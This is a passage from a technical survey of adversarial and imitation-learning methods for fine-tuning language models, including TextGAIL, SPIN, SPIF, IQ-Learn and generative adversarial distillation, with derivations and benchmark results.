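Several other groups reached similar conclusions. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019), in *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, found that RankGAN scored higher than maximum likelihood on captions in BLEU (0.376 against 0.334). It scored lower (0.147 against 0.210) on a measure that compares how often each word sequence occurs in generated and real text, and so penalises missing variety. Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, approximated the probabilities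 that text GANs assign and found the GANs substantially worse than the best language models. Semeniuta and colleagues tried 100 configurations per model and got the best adversarial results, on their main measure, with the lowest learning rate, so the best adversarial models had barely moved from their maximum-likelihood starting point.

This evidence is limited, partly because BLEU is a weak measure even of quality. When Caccia and colleagues tuned the temperature until the model's BLEU matched that of real text, the sentences made little sense. Their comparison also covered only text generated without a prompt, whereas an assistant has to respond to one.

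### TextGAIL: pretrained models on both sides

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, suspected that earlier discriminators had been too weak to provide a reliable reward. They used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, as the policy and RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 125 million, as the discriminator. The contrastive discriminator compared a real response with a generated one and split a probability of 1 between them. The generated response's share was its reward. They trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the source of GRPO's clipping rule.

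Wu and colleagues also mixed human-written demonstrations into the policy step. These made up 30 percent of the responses in each batch at first, and the share fell during training. Each demonstration received a fixed reward of 2, whatever the discriminator's score. Since a positive reward raises a response's log-probability, this amounts to doing some SFT inside reinforcement learning. The method is less convenient for models that reason before they answer, because the demonstrations would have to include the expert's reasoning, as Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*.

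TextGAIL generated text for four tasks. Two of them, image captions and news, had no prompt. In the other two, the model had to write a sentence using three given words (CommonGEN) or the ending of a short story (ROCStories). Crowd workers compared its output with that of a GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, making 500 judgements per task.

| Workers' choice | Image captions | News | CommonGEN | ROCStories |
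|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGAIL | 31.2% | 44.2% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| SFT | 27.6% | 44.2% | 34.6% | 23.4% |
| No preference | 41.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% | 16.1% |

Only the two tasks with prompts show a significant difference. Automatic scores on those tasks improved less. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable response instead of sampling one, BLEU rose from 15.74 to 16.21 on CommonGEN and from 7.44 to 7.77 on ROCStories. The share of distinct word pairs also rose, from 8.66 to 10.00 percent on CommonGEN and from 41.05 to 46.83 percent on ROCStories. Because beam search gave one response per prompt, this increase in variety across prompts doesn't show whether the policy could still answer the same prompt in several ways. When Wu and colleagues repeated the temperature comparison, TextGAIL did better on every task except news, where the difference was not significant.

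They then removed parts of the system one at a time on CommonGEN. Without demonstrations in the policy step, perplexity rose from 14.85 to 132.63, and without PPO it rose to 111.08. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Replacing the contrastive discriminator with an ordinary one reduced BLEU from 16.23 to 13.72. Starting the discriminator from random weights reduced it to 15.14, below the SFT model's 15.74. Since that version still trained on the demonstrations, the extra SFT can't explain the whole gain.

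Wu and colleagues also had the discriminator choose the sensible ending for each story in a separate dataset, where guessing would be right half the time. The pretrained discriminator chose correctly in 79.1 percent of cases, compared with 51.2 percent for the one that started from random weights, which suggests that pretraining helped it recognize sensible endings. A newly trained detector could still tell TextGAIL's output from human text with 77 percent accuracy, compared with 94 percent for the SFT model's output.

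### Why training failed and what pretraining changed

Sparse reward was one cause of failure. SeqGAN's synthetic task had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and about 10⁷⁴ possible sequences, and the discriminator gave each sampled sequence a single number. A policy with random weights would almost never sample a good sequence. Pretraining the policy helps, since most of the models that Semeniuta and colleagues tested did barely better than random without it.

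de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, managed without pretraining by rewarding every token and using large batches, which average out noise in the gradient. The larger batches helped most. Their model was roughly level with maximum likelihood on several measures, but its perplexity on news was 154 against 42. Perplexity favours maximum likelihood, which trains to reduce it, but a gap that large suggests that the model had missed much of the variety in real text.

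A discriminator can also become too strong for the policy early in training. When Yu and colleagues cut SeqGAN's pretraining to 20 passes through the data, the discriminator confidently rejected nearly everything, so almost every token got the same low reward and the policy had little to learn from. Pretraining the policy for longer fixed this in their experiment. Later systems often add a warm-up before adversarial training, and the one in *Right in the Right Way* trains the discriminator alone for 20 steps.

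A larger discriminator should, if anything, learn to tell generated text from real text sooner. Its likely benefit is a better reward once the policy writes fluently and the remaining differences are in content. TextGAIL supports this only indirectly, because its experiment isolated the effect of the discriminator's pretraining, not its size. Bou and colleagues isolated the effect of size and found that larger discriminators generally trained the same policy better, though they also had to pause the discriminator's updates when it became too accurate.

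Pretraining is less likely to prevent the loss of diversity, because a pretrained policy can still collapse onto the response that a fixed discriminator scores highest. In TextGAIL, the version that started with an untrained discriminator produced a higher share of distinct word pairs than SFT (9.14 percent against 8.66), so the discriminator's pretraining doesn't account for the added variety. None of these experiments isolates the effect of the policy's pretraining on diversity.

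*ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) identified another probable cause. A discriminator trained on summaries sampled at temperature 1 gave such summaries an average probability of 0.23 of being human. But it gave the policy's most predictable summaries 0.76, almost as much as the 0.79 it gave human-written ones. Very predictable text rarely appears in random samples, so the discriminator had not learned to reject it, and its reward would push the policy towards that text. Scialom and colleagues therefore sampled at lower temperatures during training, which exposed the discriminator to predictable text, and kept some older samples in its training data so that it would not forget them. They reported that this approach, used with pretrained models, gave better results than maximum likelihood on three tasks.

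*InitialGAN* (2022) then beat maximum likelihood without pretraining. But its policy had to generate text token by token during training, which was too slow for large datasets, whereas maximum likelihood can process all the tokens of a text in parallel. The conclusion of Caccia and colleagues, which papers such as *RADAR* (2026) still cite, concerned small networks writing without prompts and no longer holds for adversarial training in general. With large language models as both policy and discriminator, Bou and colleagues beat SFT on two of three tasks with checkable answers.

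## Self-play fine-tuning: the model as its own discriminator

A separate discriminator is a second large network to store and train. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng et al., 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that needs only the policy and an earlier copy of it. SPIN uses the ratio between the two copies' probabilities for a response as the discriminator's score, and it requires no reinforcement learning.

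### Writing the reward as a log-ratio

A policy step with a KL penalty of weight β has the solution

π_new(y|x) = π_old(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The policy that a reward would produce therefore determines that reward up to a constant for each prompt. Chen and colleagues search over policies directly and use the log-ratio as the discriminator's score.

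The discriminator trains on pairs. For each prompt, y is the expert's demonstration and y′ is a response sampled from the old policy, and the discriminator should score y higher. The logistic loss for this is the average of ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels and

m = β ln( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) ) − β ln( π(y′|x) / π_old(y′|x) )

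Minimising this loss trains the discriminator. The resulting π is also the best policy for that discriminator's reward, so the policy needs no separate optimisation step. In the next round, π becomes π_old and generates new responses.

SPIN uses the same formula as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses with preference labels. SPIN treats the demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own response as the rejected one, so it needs no preference labels.

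Suppose the expert answers the question about Friday with "Yes, probably" and the old policy answers with "Yes, gladly". With β = 1, the margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693. A policy equal to the expert has log-ratios of 1.386 and −0.470 for the two responses, so the margin is 1.856 and the loss drops to 0.145. For the reverse pair, in which the expert wrote "gladly" and the old policy "probably", the loss rises to 2.001. The average loss over all possible pairs is lowest when the policy equals the expert.

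### How far one round goes

For other values of β the minimum is elsewhere. Chen and colleagues prove that a round trained to the exact minimum ends at

π_new ∝ π_old · u^(1/β)

which is the same update as a policy step with reward ln u. Apart from a constant, each round therefore multiplies ln u by 1 − 1/β. With β = 2 the mismatch halves every round. With β = ½ it changes sign, so the second round returns the policy to where it began, and the policy alternates forever. Below ½, the mismatch grows.

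In every round but the last, Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the factor −9. In the Friday example, one exact round with this β would give "Yes, probably" all but about a millionth of the probability. Their model did not collapse this way, presumably because they trained for only two passes through the data at a very low learning rate and so stopped far short of the minimum. In the last round they raised β to 5, in line with their own advice to take smaller steps near the target.

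They also prove that a policy equal to the expert minimizes the loss for any β, so further training can't lower the loss from there, but they don't prove that training reaches this policy.

### SPIN's results in 2024

The starting model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 chat dialogues. In the first round it answered 50,000 of the prompts, and Chen and colleagues trained it on the resulting pairs. Later rounds combined 50,000 new responses with the 50,000 from the round before. Generating the responses took about an hour and a half per round on eight graphics cards, and training took four to nine hours.

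The table shows the average score over six benchmarks, along with the individual scores for three of them. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and MMLU covers exam knowledge.

| Model | Average of six | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
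| DPO on 62,000 preference pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

SPIN improved the model using demonstrations on which further SFT had apparently stopped helping, and from the second round it beat a model trained on preference labels from GPT-4. Training longer on the first round's responses never reached the second round's score, so generating new negative examples mattered. The gains shrank every round, from 2.66 points to 0.19.

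Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human but also note that OpenAI's Turbo models produced the dialogues, so the expert was a stronger language model. None of these benchmarks measures how close the policy came to that expert. One of their sample outputs suggests that the policy sometimes copied the expert's habits more readily than the substance of its answers. Asked how the economy of the English town of Horsham compares with its neighbours, the expert says it has no access to current data and recommends official sources. After three rounds, the policy also opened by disclaiming access to recent data, but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3 percent a year from a 2019 report.

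### SPIN as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN in the same family as GAIL. They write the game as

max_r min_π σ( E_expert[r] − E_π[r] ) − ψ(r)

The link function σ determines how the objective depends on the gap between the average rewards of the expert and the policy, and the regulariser ψ penalises some reward functions more than others. Each choice of σ and ψ gives a different distance between expert and policy.

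| Method | Link σ(t) | Regulariser ψ(r) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | t | none up to a cap R_max on the reward's size, infinite beyond it | total variation |
| SPIN | −ln(1 + e^(−t)) | the same | KL |
| IQ-Learn | t | average r² over the expert's data | chi-squared |
| LS-IQ and SPIF | t | average r² over an even mixture of expert and policy | chi-squared to the mixture |

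IQ-Learn and LS-IQ come from robot control, and SPIF is the new algorithm that Li and colleagues derive from the table.

In the total variation row, rewards are capped at R_max in absolute value, so the best discriminator gives +R_max to every response that is more likely under the expert than under the policy, and −R_max to every response that is less likely. The total variation in the Friday example is 0.3, so the gap is 2 × 0.3 × R_max = 0.6 R_max. SPIN enforces no cap, and without one the gap would be infinite whenever the policy differs from the expert.

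The KL entry describes the sequence of rounds, not the loss within a round. Chen and colleagues show that the minimum of the logistic loss is ln 2 minus a Jensen-Shannon divergence between pairs in their true order and the same pairs swapped. Li and colleagues get KL from a lemma about repeated rounds. When β is at least 1, each exact round multiplies the forward KL by at most 1 − 1/β. In the Friday example, the forward KL starts at 0.320, so with β = 2 it must fall to 0.160 or less after one round, and it actually falls to 0.090. The lemma doesn't cover the β of 0.1 that SPIN used for most of its training.

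### Why SPIN's reward has no bound

The logistic loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without ever levelling off at a finite margin. A large model can memorise the demonstrations, so it can separate every pair and keep widening the margin. A demonstration's reward can't exceed −β ln π_old(y|x), its value when the new policy is certain to write that demonstration, but a rejected response's reward falls without limit as its probability approaches zero. Because the loss depends only on the margin between the two rewards, the demonstration can also become less likely, as long as the rejected response loses probability faster.

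Li and colleagues point out that this is especially harmful when the policy's response was at least as good as the demonstration. SPIN always treats the policy's response as worse, and its loss does not limit how tightly the model fits such a pair.

Their remedy is to penalise the square of the reward on both kinds of response. The discriminator then maximises

E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − (c/2) · ( E_expert[r²] + E_π[r²] )

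Writing P for the expert and setting the derivative to zero at each response gives P − π = c·r·(P + π), so the best reward is

r = (1/c) · (P − π)/(P + π) = (1/c) · (u − 1)/(u + 1)

This equals (2D − 1)/c, where D is the output of an optimal GAN discriminator, so it always lies between −1/c and 1/c. With c = 2, it is −0.115 for "Yes, gladly", 0.3 for "Yes, probably" and 0 for "No, sorry". In effect, the regulariser replaces the discriminator's log-odds with its probability, rescaled to this range.

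The penalty needs both halves because, if it covers only the expert's responses, as in IQ-Learn, the best reward is (1 − 1/u)/(2c), which falls without limit for responses the expert would almost never give. *LS-IQ* (2023) had already introduced the mixture penalty for robot control and shown that it leads to a bounded chi-squared divergence.

SPIF (self-play imitation fine-tuning) puts SPIN's log-ratio into this objective. Completing the square turns the loss into a regression:

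½ E_expert[ (β ln(π/π_old) − 1/c)² ] + ½ E_old[ (β ln(π/π_old) + 1/c)² ]

The loss pulls the reward of each demonstration towards 1/c and that of each old response towards −1/c, even if the reward has overshot its target. A further penalty on the squared log-ratio keeps each round's model close to the previous round's. Because the loss no longer compares two responses to the same prompt, β ln Z(x) doesn't cancel, and Li and colleagues omit that term.

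The experiments used c = 2 and β = 0.001. With these values, a reward of 0.5 would require the new policy to make a demonstration e^500 times as probable as the old policy did. If the old policy gave every token of a 256-token demonstration a probability of one half, a new policy that gave every token a probability of one would raise the reward only to 0.18. Rewards for ordinary demonstrations therefore never reach the upper bound. The greater stability probably comes from the squared loss, which penalises large deviations in both directions, and from the extra penalty. Removing that penalty lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on all four benchmarks. The largest drop, from 71.92 to 70.05, was on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

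### What the convergence theorem assumes

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the duality gap, which measures how much the two players could still gain by changing their strategies alone. It is zero at a saddle point. After K rounds, the gap is at most of order

(D + B) · R_max² / √K

where D is the largest KL divergence from the expert to any policy in the model class, and B measures how far apart the permitted rewards can be. Four times as many rounds halve the bound.

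The theorem assumes that the model class contains the expert's policy and that the class of permitted rewards contains the true reward. The second assumption is harder to satisfy when the cap on rewards is tighter. The theorem also requires a linear link, so it doesn't cover SPIN's usual logistic loss. Its result applies to the average of the policies from all the rounds, whereas a trainer keeps the last one. Li and colleagues acknowledge the limits of the first assumption and the gap between the average and the last policy.

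They take the factor R_max² as an argument for bounded rewards, but some of the advantage of bounding rewards is only a change of units. The duality gap is measured in units of reward, so halving every reward halves the gap between the same two players without bringing the policy closer to the expert.

### SPIF's results

Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples and compared SPIF with SFT, SPIN and *SPACE* (2025), an earlier attempt to stabilise self-play. The table shows the mean score on four benchmarks (Arc Challenge, MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) after three rounds, calculated from the individual scores. It also shows accuracy on GSM8K for the two models they tested on it.

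| Method | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-14B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2 | 63.2 | 72.9 | 84.91 | 33.36 |
| SFT | 64.9 | 64.3 | 73.3 | 85.67 | 36.94 |
| SPIN | 64.8 | 64.5 | 73.4 | 86.31 | 39.13 |
| SPACE | 65.7 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 87.24 | 39.52 |
| SPIF | 66.7 | 65.5 | 74.0 | 88.55 | 40.44 |

SPIF scored highest in every column, by about half a point to a little over one point. SPIN was almost level with SFT on the four-benchmark mean, a much weaker result than in 2024. The comparison differs from the original, in which SPIN started from a model already trained with SFT on the same data.

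SPIF's training was also steadier than SPIN's. The size of SPIN's gradient started near 10⁴ and soon fell to about 10⁻⁴, as we would expect once a logistic loss has separated its pairs, while SPIF's stayed between 10 and 100. In a six-round run, SPIF's average benchmark score stopped improving after the third round. Li and colleagues attribute this to imitation itself, since a method that copies a fixed expert has a fixed ceiling. Chen and colleagues had described the same limit. The benchmarks can't confirm that explanation, because they don't measure whether the policy had matched the expert by the third round.

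### What is still adversarial

Within each round, SPIN keeps the old policy fixed and trains only one network, and the same update makes that network both a better discriminator and a better policy. This avoids the conflict in the original game, where one network is trained to raise a quantity that the other is trained to lower.

Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, analysed the extreme case, in which a model learns to distinguish the data from its own samples and a new copy of the model replaces the old one after every step. The expected gradient turns out to be exactly half that of maximum likelihood, the objective behind SFT. The same calculation works for SPIN. At the start of a round, when π equals π_old, the expected gradient of the loss is

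−(β/2) · ( E_expert[∇ln π(y|x)] − E_old[∇ln π(y′|x)] )

The second average is zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves the SFT gradient times β/2. If SPIN refreshed its opponent after every step, its updates would on average match those of SFT with a different learning rate, but they would be noisier.

SPIN differs from SFT because it keeps the opponent fixed for a whole round. Once the policy has moved, a pair with margin m gets the weight 1/(1 + e^m), so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well. The gradient terms from the opponent's responses also stop averaging to zero, and the loss pushes the probability of those responses down.

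Statisticians know this setup as noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns a distribution by distinguishing real data from artificial samples. Nowozin and colleagues describe it as a GAN whose generator stays fixed and whose discriminator contains the model being learned. With β = 1, SPIN's loss is the "ranking" version, which picks the real item out of a set, here of two. Olmin, Lindqvist and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the connection between Noise-Contrastive Estimation and Contrastive Divergence* that the ranking version is equivalent to maximum likelihood with a particular form of importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Each round of SPIN is therefore closer to SFT, which is maximum-likelihood training, than to a GAN.

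The training is adversarial across rounds because the improved policy supplies the negative examples for the next round. Each round therefore responds to the policy's current mistakes, which is also an advantage of the min-max game. But rounds with a small β can overshoot, just as two alternating networks can.

Sharing the weights also limits the discriminator. It can use a difference between expert and policy only by changing token probabilities, and it cannot read a finished answer and reason about it before giving a verdict. A separate language model can, but the policy then has to learn from its verdicts by reinforcement learning.

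### IQ-Learn: a language model's logits as rewards

A second way to remove the discriminator works token by token. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for control tasks, replaces the reward with a function Q(s, a). In text, this is the reward for writing token a after prefix s, plus the value of everything that follows. The value of a prefix and the policy both follow from Q:

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s, a), π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

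This is exactly how a language model turns its raw scores, or logits, into probabilities, so the logits can serve as Q. The reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

where s′ is the prefix with the new token attached and γ is the discount. For a fixed policy, each reward corresponds to exactly one Q, so a trainer can optimise Q alone and needs neither a discriminator nor an opponent. *RIZE* (2025), a later paper on imitation in control, accordingly describes IQ-Learn as a departure from adversarial training.

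Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the chi-squared version of IQ-Learn for language models. Their loss is an average over the tokens of the demonstrations:

−ln π(a|s) + λ · ( V(s) + ln π(a|s) − γV(s′) )²

The first term is the SFT loss. Since V(s) + ln π(a|s) equals Q(s, a), the expression inside the square is the implicit reward, and the second term keeps rewards small. Setting λ to 0 gives SFT. A trainer can compute the loss from stored demonstrations alone, without sampling from the policy.

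The second term affects the policy only indirectly. Adding the same number to all the logits at a prefix changes V but not the token probabilities. With one demonstration per prompt, a model that could set V separately at every prefix could therefore make this penalty zero without changing any probabilities, and would end up with the same policy as SFT. The penalty can change the policy only because a real network computes all its logits from the same weights. It therefore acts mainly as a regulariser, and we expect it to help most when data are scarce.

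The experiments partly support this. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model on summarisation, translation and GSM8K. When they trained on small subsets of a summarisation dataset, SFT overfitted and got worse as training went on, whereas IQ-Learn did not. On GSM8K, however, IQ-Learn's gains were about the same at every dataset size.

With full datasets, the T5 models gained a little in task performance and more in diversity, measured by how little a model's outputs overlapped. Rewarding entropy directly during SFT was a poor substitute, and a strong entropy bonus ruined the larger models' summaries. The PaLM 2 comparison also covered a range of sampling temperatures, which addresses the objection that Caccia and colleagues raised against early text GANs. IQ-Learn scored higher than SFT at low temperatures on all three tasks, while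 SFT offered the better trade-off between performance and diversity in part of the lower-scoring range.

GAIL was much harder to train. On T5, it had to start from a policy already trained with SFT and include an SFT term in its loss, and on PaLM 2, Wulfmeier and colleagues found it very difficult to stabilise. It was also slower. On the largest T5 model, an update took 1,031 milliseconds for SFT, 1,355 for IQ-Learn and 1,410 for GAIL, and sampling responses for GAIL took another 1,823 milliseconds per batch.

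Adding the policy's own samples to IQ-Learn raised diversity considerably but barely changed task performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain that a language model can't take back a wrong token, so it has less to learn from its own mistakes than a robot that can steer back on course. The samples also made the implicit rewards more informative. For a version trained with some of these samples, the rank correlation between a response's total reward and its quality score was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, compared with −0.05 for SFT on both, but it was 0.17 on GSM8K.

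### The reward inside supervised fine-tuning

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that SFT is itself a special case of IQ-Learn, with no discount and no penalty on the reward. The simplified IQ-Learn objective is the expert's average of

Σ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) inside the sum splits it into Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] and Σ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)]. The first part is the sum of the token log-probabilities. In the second part, everything cancels except V(s₀), because the value after the last token is zero. V(s₀) then cancels with the final term. This leaves the log-probability of the demonstration, which SFT maximises, and matches the formula of Wulfmeier and colleagues at λ = 0.

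*Beyond Imitation* concludes that SFT also learns a dense reward, one that scores every token. The algebra is correct, but SFT alone doesn't determine each token's reward. In the Friday example, the expert's log-probabilities are −0.105 for "Yes" and −0.811 for "probably". If the empty prefix and the prefix "Yes" both have value 0, these are also the rewards. Adding 1 to every logit after "Yes" changes the rewards to −1.105 and 0.189. The policy and the total of −0.916 stay the same, but "probably" now has the higher reward. The paper proves that an accurate policy implies an accurate reward, but only with a strongly convex penalty on the reward, which the equivalence with SFT leaves out.

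For their algorithm, Li, Vu and colleagues avoid the unknown values and reward each token with

ln π_SFT(a|s) − ln π_half(a|s)

where π_half is a checkpoint from halfway through SFT. This is close to the exact ratio that Sun and van der Schaar computed between the SFT model and the initial model, though it applies to single tokens and starts from a later baseline. It has no opponent either, and the reward stays fixed while the policy trains on it. In one illustration, they changed a factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct wage calculation, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit.

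The experiments used four pretrained models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o compared each method's responses with those from plain SFT on three sets of prompts, counting ties as half a win. The new method won 55 to 67 percent of its comparisons, and SPIN won 51 to 59 percent. Giving the new method's whole reward at the end of the response, instead of token by token, lowered the win rate by less than 3 points on each set for the Llama model and by 11 to 14 points for the Mistral model.

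The baseline, π_half, mattered even more. Without it, the reward is just the log-probability, as the equivalence with SFT suggests. Log-probabilities are never positive, so this reward favours short responses, and the win rate against SFT fell to between 40 and 51 percent.

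## Generative Adversarial Distillation: imitating a model seen only through its text

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) returns to a separate discriminator that trains alongside the policy. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) introduced it for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Companies often provide only the text their commercial models generate, so the usual method has been SFT on that text. GAD instead trains the discriminator to estimate the density ratio.

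The expert was GPT-5-Chat. The policies were three Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters (3B, 7B and 14B) and two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Distillation papers call the expert the teacher and the policy the student.

### The game and its training loop

GAD's discriminator gives each response a score s, which can be any number. The value function is

max_π min_s E[ −ln σ( s(y) − s(y′) ) ]

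where y is the expert's response to a prompt, y′ is the policy's response to the same prompt, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the expert's response above the policy's. The policy tries to raise it, and GAD simplifies the policy's task to maximising its own average score.

Training has a warm-up followed by the game itself:

1. For one epoch, the policy trains by SFT on the expert's responses, while the discriminator learns to separate the expert's responses from the policy's.
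2. The policy then samples eight responses to each prompt in a batch of 256.
3. GRPO normalises the eight scores and updates the policy.
4. The discriminator pairs each of the eight responses with the expert's stored response and updates on the loss above.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat for two epochs. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output layer that produces the score. Ye and colleagues used about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-5-Chat answered each prompt once, before training began. Training the 14B model took about 30 hours on 16 H100 graphics cards.

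### What the pairwise loss learns

Suppose we see two responses to the same prompt, a and b, and know that the expert wrote one and the policy the other. The expert wrote a and the policy wrote b with probability P(a)π(b), and the reverse happened with probability P(b)π(a). The chance that a is the expert's is therefore

P(a)π(b) / ( P(a)π(b) + P(b)π(a) ) = u(a) / ( u(a) + u(b) ) = σ( ln u(a) − ln u(b) )

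The loss is lowest when σ(s(a) − s(b)) equals this chance for every pair, so the best score is

s(y) = ln u(y) + c(x)

where c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this result. In the Friday example, the best scores are −0.470 for "Yes, gladly", 1.386 for "Yes, probably" and 0 for "No, sorry", each plus the same constant.

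The log-ratio ln u is the reward for reverse KL, as in AIRL. With an ideal discriminator, GAD's policy step therefore moves towards lower reverse KL. This is an inference from the loss, since Ye and colleagues don't name the divergence the step reduces.

GRPO then subtracts the group's mean from each reward, which removes c(x), and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of ten responses in the policy's proportions, the scores become −0.42 for each "gladly", 2.90 for "probably" and 0.42 for "sorry". These scores would be the same if every log-ratio were a tenth as large. The division thus keeps the direction of the update for each prompt but discards the size of the mismatch, so a prompt on which the policy nearly matches the expert can cause as large an update as one on which it is far off. Near the end of the game, the remaining differences between scores are mostly the discriminator's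 errors, and GRPO scales those up too.

The loss corresponds to a different divergence. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) introduced discriminators trained on the difference between a real sample's score and a generated one's. RARO, a method for training reasoning models, also uses a pairwise critic. *On Relativistic f-Divergences* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2019) proves that the best value of such an objective is a true divergence, zero only when the two distributions match. The proof requires a concave function of the score difference that is 0 at 0, has a nonzero slope there, and reaches a positive maximum on the positive side. GAD's log-sigmoid meets these conditions once ln 2 is added to it. If the distributions matched, the loss could not fall below ln 2, about 0.693. In the Friday example it can fall to 0.570, which is 0.123 lower, and the divergence is twice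 that gap, 0.246.

A policy step that raised this loss exactly would use a reward that levels off for responses the expert would almost never give. GAD simplifies the reward to the raw score, which falls without limit for such responses and makes GAD more mode-seeking.

Ye and colleagues saw this behaviour in a toy experiment with ten possible outputs, where the expert was a mixture of bell curves and the policy a single bell curve. SFT spread the policy over all the outputs, while GAD concentrated it on the expert's modes that it could reach. This agrees with the derivation, but a single bell curve is limited to one peak, like the driver in the earlier example, and language models are not. Ye and colleagues also attribute GAD's results on language models to mode-seeking, but their tests of those models rate responses one at a time, so they can't show whether the policy lost part of the expert's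 range.

### Results against supervised fine-tuning

GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then rated it and the policy's answer from 1 to 10. The score in the table is the policy's rating as a percentage of the two ratings combined, so 50 means the policy matched GPT-4o. The last three columns give average scores on prompts from three other sources, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna.

| Policy | LMSYS, before | LMSYS, SFT | LMSYS, GAD | Others, before | Others, SFT | Others, GAD |
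|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

GAD beat SFT for every model on every test set. The gaps look small partly because of the scale. If GPT-4o gave its own answers an 8, the 14B model's scores of 50.6 with SFT and 52.1 with GAD would mean ratings of about 8.2 and 8.7. The human evaluation covered the 7B, 14B and Llama 8B models. In almost all comparisons, annotators preferred GAD's response more than half the time and the other response less than 30 percent of the time. With Qwen2.5-14B as the expert and the two Llama models as policies, GAD beat SFT in seven of eight comparisons.

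GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on LMSYS and 49.8 on the other sets, so the 14B model outscored the expert it was imitating. If its gains had come from resembling the expert more closely, they should have stopped at the expert's score. The answer lengths also suggest that something other than closer imitation was happening. On LMSYS, the expert's answers averaged 329 tokens, the 14B SFT model's 319, and the 14B GAD model's 439. All five GAD models wrote longer answers than the expert on all four test sets. An accurate discriminator would have penalised the extra length, because length is easy to detect. GPT-4o's instructions, however, listed level of detail among the qualities to rate.

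The SFT version of the 14B model also shared more short word sequences with the expert than the GAD version did. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that SFT memorises local patterns while GAD learns the expert's overall style. That may be right, but SFT matched the expert more closely on the two kinds of resemblance they measured, length and wording. They also picked the checkpoint to report by GPT-4o score, from those with responses of acceptable length, so the reported scores are probably somewhat too high.

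Two groups later reran GAD and SFT with GPT-5-Chat as the expert. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with one adversarial epoch instead of two. GAD beat SFT in 14 of 16 comparisons, but its average lead over all 16 was 0.4 points, clearly smaller than in the original tests. Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen 7B and a Llama 8B model. Across three judges, GAD's average lead over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points for the Qwen model and from 1.1 to 2.4 for the Llama model, compared with about 1.7 and 1.0 points in the original tests. GAD therefore still beat SFT on average, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the judge.

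### Warm-up, loss and a frozen discriminator

Removing parts of the method lowered its scores:

| Policy and version | LMSYS | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
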